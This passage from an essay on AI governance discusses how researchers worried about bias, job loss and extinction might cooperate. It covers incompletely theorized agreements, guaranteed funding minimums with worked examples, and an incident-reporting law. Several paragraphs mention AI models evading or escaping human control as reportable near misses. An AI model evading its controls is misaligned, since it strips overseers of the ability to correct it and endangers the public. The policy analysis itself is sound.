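Each of the four dimensions is a matter of degree, and a harm can be near on one and distant on another. The examples below apply them to the harms compared so far.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool rejects qualified applicants | Current | Immediate | High | Limited for each tool |
| Biased decisions entrench inequality for generations | Current | Distant | Low | High |
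| AI replaces nearly all human work | Advanced | Years or decades | Disputed | Very high |
| Loss of control ends in extinction | Advanced | Unknown, possibly sudden | Low | Highest |

Researchers can easily miss the second row if they divide everything into near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this is why the research community has neglected the lasting effects of existing systems. An ethics researcher who studies how today's systems entrench inequality and a safety researcher who studies permanent losses of human control share an interest in irreversible change, even though one works on simple software and the other on the most advanced models.

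The labels can also hide what people are arguing about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to Bostrom's warnings about extinction by citing a survey to show that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now. A better forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive couldn't have settled that disagreement.

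They recommend that researchers state such assumptions openly and separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Two officials who differ on how quickly AI will improve can agree on what evidence would change their minds. But if they differ on whether governments owe more to people alive today than to future generations, no test of an AI model will settle it. Officials can use the four dimensions to identify either kind of disagreement, but not to decide how to divide a government's budget.

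### Backing one policy for different reasons

A group may be able to act without settling its disagreements. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People reach one when they agree on a decision but not on the theory behind it. For example, one person might want to protect an endangered species because it has value in itself, another because it might yield a medicine, and a third because God created it. All three can vote for the same law. Stix and Maas propose that people concerned about AI's near-term effects and people concerned about its long-term effects cooperate in the same way on selected policies while keeping their own views.

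Independent audits are an obvious area for cooperation, since they could expose both biased systems and ones that resist human control. People who worry most about bias and people who worry most about extinction can both support a law that gives auditors access to AI systems, without agreeing on which harm is worse.

Such agreements work best if the policy addresses each group's concern about equally well. Disputes start when the groups have to settle details they had left open and their concerns favor different choices. For example, an audit law has to specify which systems auditors inspect first. People worried about bias will want to start with systems used for hiring, credit and benefits, while people worried about extinction will want to start with a handful of frontier models.

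Safeguards can also conflict with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh review research which found that methods for reducing toxic language in a model can bias it against marginalised groups. An auditor checking only for toxic language would therefore approve a change that an auditor checking only for fairness would reject. Roytburg and Miller suggest a joint test in which a model must treat groups fairly while resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. This wouldn't remove the trade-off, but developers could no longer pass one test by quietly doing worse on the other.

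### Guaranteeing each harm a minimum

People who rank the harms differently can also cooperate by guaranteeing work on each harm a minimum amount of money or staff, and using a ranking only to allocate the rest. Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on extinction risk, bias and job loss. If each gets at least $15 million, only the remaining $55 million is in dispute. If the top-ranked harm gets all of that, its total is $70 million.

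If the ranking is right, the guarantee reduces the amount of harm prevented. Suppose $1 million spent on the best of the three programmes prevents 5 units of harm, and $1 million on either of the others prevents 1. The government doesn't know for certain which programme is best.

| | Ranking is right | Ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All $100 million to the top-ranked harm | 500 units | 100 units |
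| $15 million minimum for each harm | 380 units | 160 units |

The minimum loses 120 units if the ranking is right and gains 60 if it is wrong. For the minimum to come out ahead on average, the ranking would have to be wrong more than two times in three, which is worse than picking one of the three harms at random. So if every million does the same amount of good, uncertainty about the ranking is not enough to justify a minimum.

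The case becomes much better if the first few million do the most good, as they often do. If the first $15 million spent on each programme prevents twice as much harm per dollar as later spending, the figures change:

| | Ranking is right | Ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All $100 million to the top-ranked harm | 575 units | 115 units |
| $15 million minimum for each harm | 485 units | 265 units |

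The minimum now loses 90 units if the ranking is right and gains 150 if it is wrong. On average, it gains more than it loses if the ranking has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being wrong, which is plausible given how much experts disagree about extinction. A minimum may also be worth the loss if it keeps a group in the coalition, since a programme that loses its political support prevents no harm.

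Setting a minimum for every harm still requires deciding what counts as a separate harm. With three harms, a $15 million minimum leaves more than half of the budget free. If the government adopted all 24 risks from the MIT repository instead, the minimums would total $360 million, more than three times the budget. Every group has a reason to present its own concern as a separate category, so groups can end up arguing about the list instead of the ranking. A minimum also guarantees only that money is spent, so an agency could spend its $15 million for bias on conferences and say it had kept its promise.

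### How incident reporting would work in practice

A law that makes companies report serious AI failures would test all three proposals. People concerned about discrimination would learn about patterns that no single applicant can see. Safety researchers would learn about near misses, such as a model that evaded its controls but did no damage. These are valuable because there is no past extinction to study. Careful developers would also benefit if the law applied to rivals who now keep their failures secret.

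Support for such a law is uneven, at least among researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers classed as critical bridging discussed public oversight, a theme that includes auditing and incident reporting, compared with only 1 of the 21 ethics papers in that class. The theme also appeared in 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confronted the safety field. Ethics researchers who care about oversight are therefore not hard to find, but a coalition would have to recruit some of them from among the safety field's critics.

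The first conflict would be over what to report. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, like the one in OpenAI's governance framework, would exclude almost every case of bias. But if companies had to report every disputed decision, officials would have far more reports than they could read. The four dimensions suggest separate triggers for different kinds of problem. A company could report actual discrimination once it affected, say, 1,000 people, because that harm is certain. It could report any escape from human control, even one that hurt nobody, because the potential harm is extreme.

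The coalition would also disagree about secrecy. A rejected applicant needs to know that a hiring tool was biased before they can complain or sue. But a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls, or helped someone break into a bank, could teach others to do the same. A sensible law would require publication of the system's name, the number of people affected and the remedy, but restrict dangerous technical details to officials and approved researchers. Companies would lobby to have embarrassing facts restricted too, so someone independent would have to decide what to withhold.

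A coalition against AI "bias" may split once its members have to define the word. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that 36.1 per cent of articles on AI harms in right-wing American outlets covered discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9 per cent in left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets complained of prejudice against conservatives and of a Google model that drew America's founders as people of colour, while the left-wing outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour and that facial recognition had led to a wrongful arrest. Politicians from both parties might vote for a law on reporting AI bias to an agency, then fight over which complaints the agency should accept.

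The coalition could pass the law without agreeing on how the agency should divide its time between the harms, but the agency's director would have to decide that when allocating staff. Suppose the agency receives 9,900 reports of discrimination and 100 of models evading control, and has enough staff to investigate 5,000 discrimination reports a year if it did nothing else. If a control report takes as long as 20 discrimination reports, investigating all 100 would leave time for 3,000 discrimination reports, or about 30 per cent of them. If the agency were required to investigate at least 4,000 discrimination reports, it would have time for only 50 control reports.

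Workers would gain least from an incident-reporting law, because a lawful redundancy isn't an AI failure. Trade unions would have little reason to support the law unless it included a separate duty to report job cuts. In November 2025, the American senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make large companies tell the government how many people they had laid off because of AI. Combining the two duties in one law would attract more supporters, but also opposition from every large employer instead of mainly from technology companies. Supporters of incident reporting might reasonably prefer two laws and promise to campaign for both.

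### Coalitions that name several harms

Two public appeals in the autumn of 2025 were meant to unite people with different fears about AI. In September, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. The dangers it listed included engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. Almost anyone worried about AI could find their concern on the list, partly because the signatories left governments to decide the limits.

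The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute that October, was much more specific. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble raised concerns about economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and civil liberties, threats to national security and possible human extinction. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as they had the 2023 statement on extinction. So did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. These people agree on very little else, so the statement is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement.

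The ban would address some of the listed concerns better than others. If it worked, it would prevent extinction caused by superintelligence and the unemployment that such a system might bring. It wouldn't prevent job losses from less capable AI, which have already begun. The preamble's mention of civil liberties and dignity could cover discrimination, but the ban wouldn't reduce the discrimination that exists now, such as that caused by biased hiring tools. People who agree with AlgorithmWatch that superintelligence already gets too much attention have little reason to join a campaign with superintelligence in its name.

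Signatories also differ in which of the two conditions for lifting the ban matters more to them. A scientific consensus on safety would address the fear of extinction, but it wouldn't protect workers, because a superintelligence that people controlled perfectly could still do their jobs. Workers would have to rely on the other condition, public support. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, signatories who had worried only about extinction might want the ban lifted, while those who had worried about jobs would want to keep it. The coalition can avoid that disagreement while both conditions remain unmet.

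A coalition could prepare for such a split by writing down what each group would get and when. For example, supporters of a ban on superintelligence could commit to campaigning now for audits of hiring software, in return for the support of civil rights groups. The groups would not have to agree on which harm is worse, but each would have to spend some time and influence on a cause it ranks lower and trust the other to do the same.
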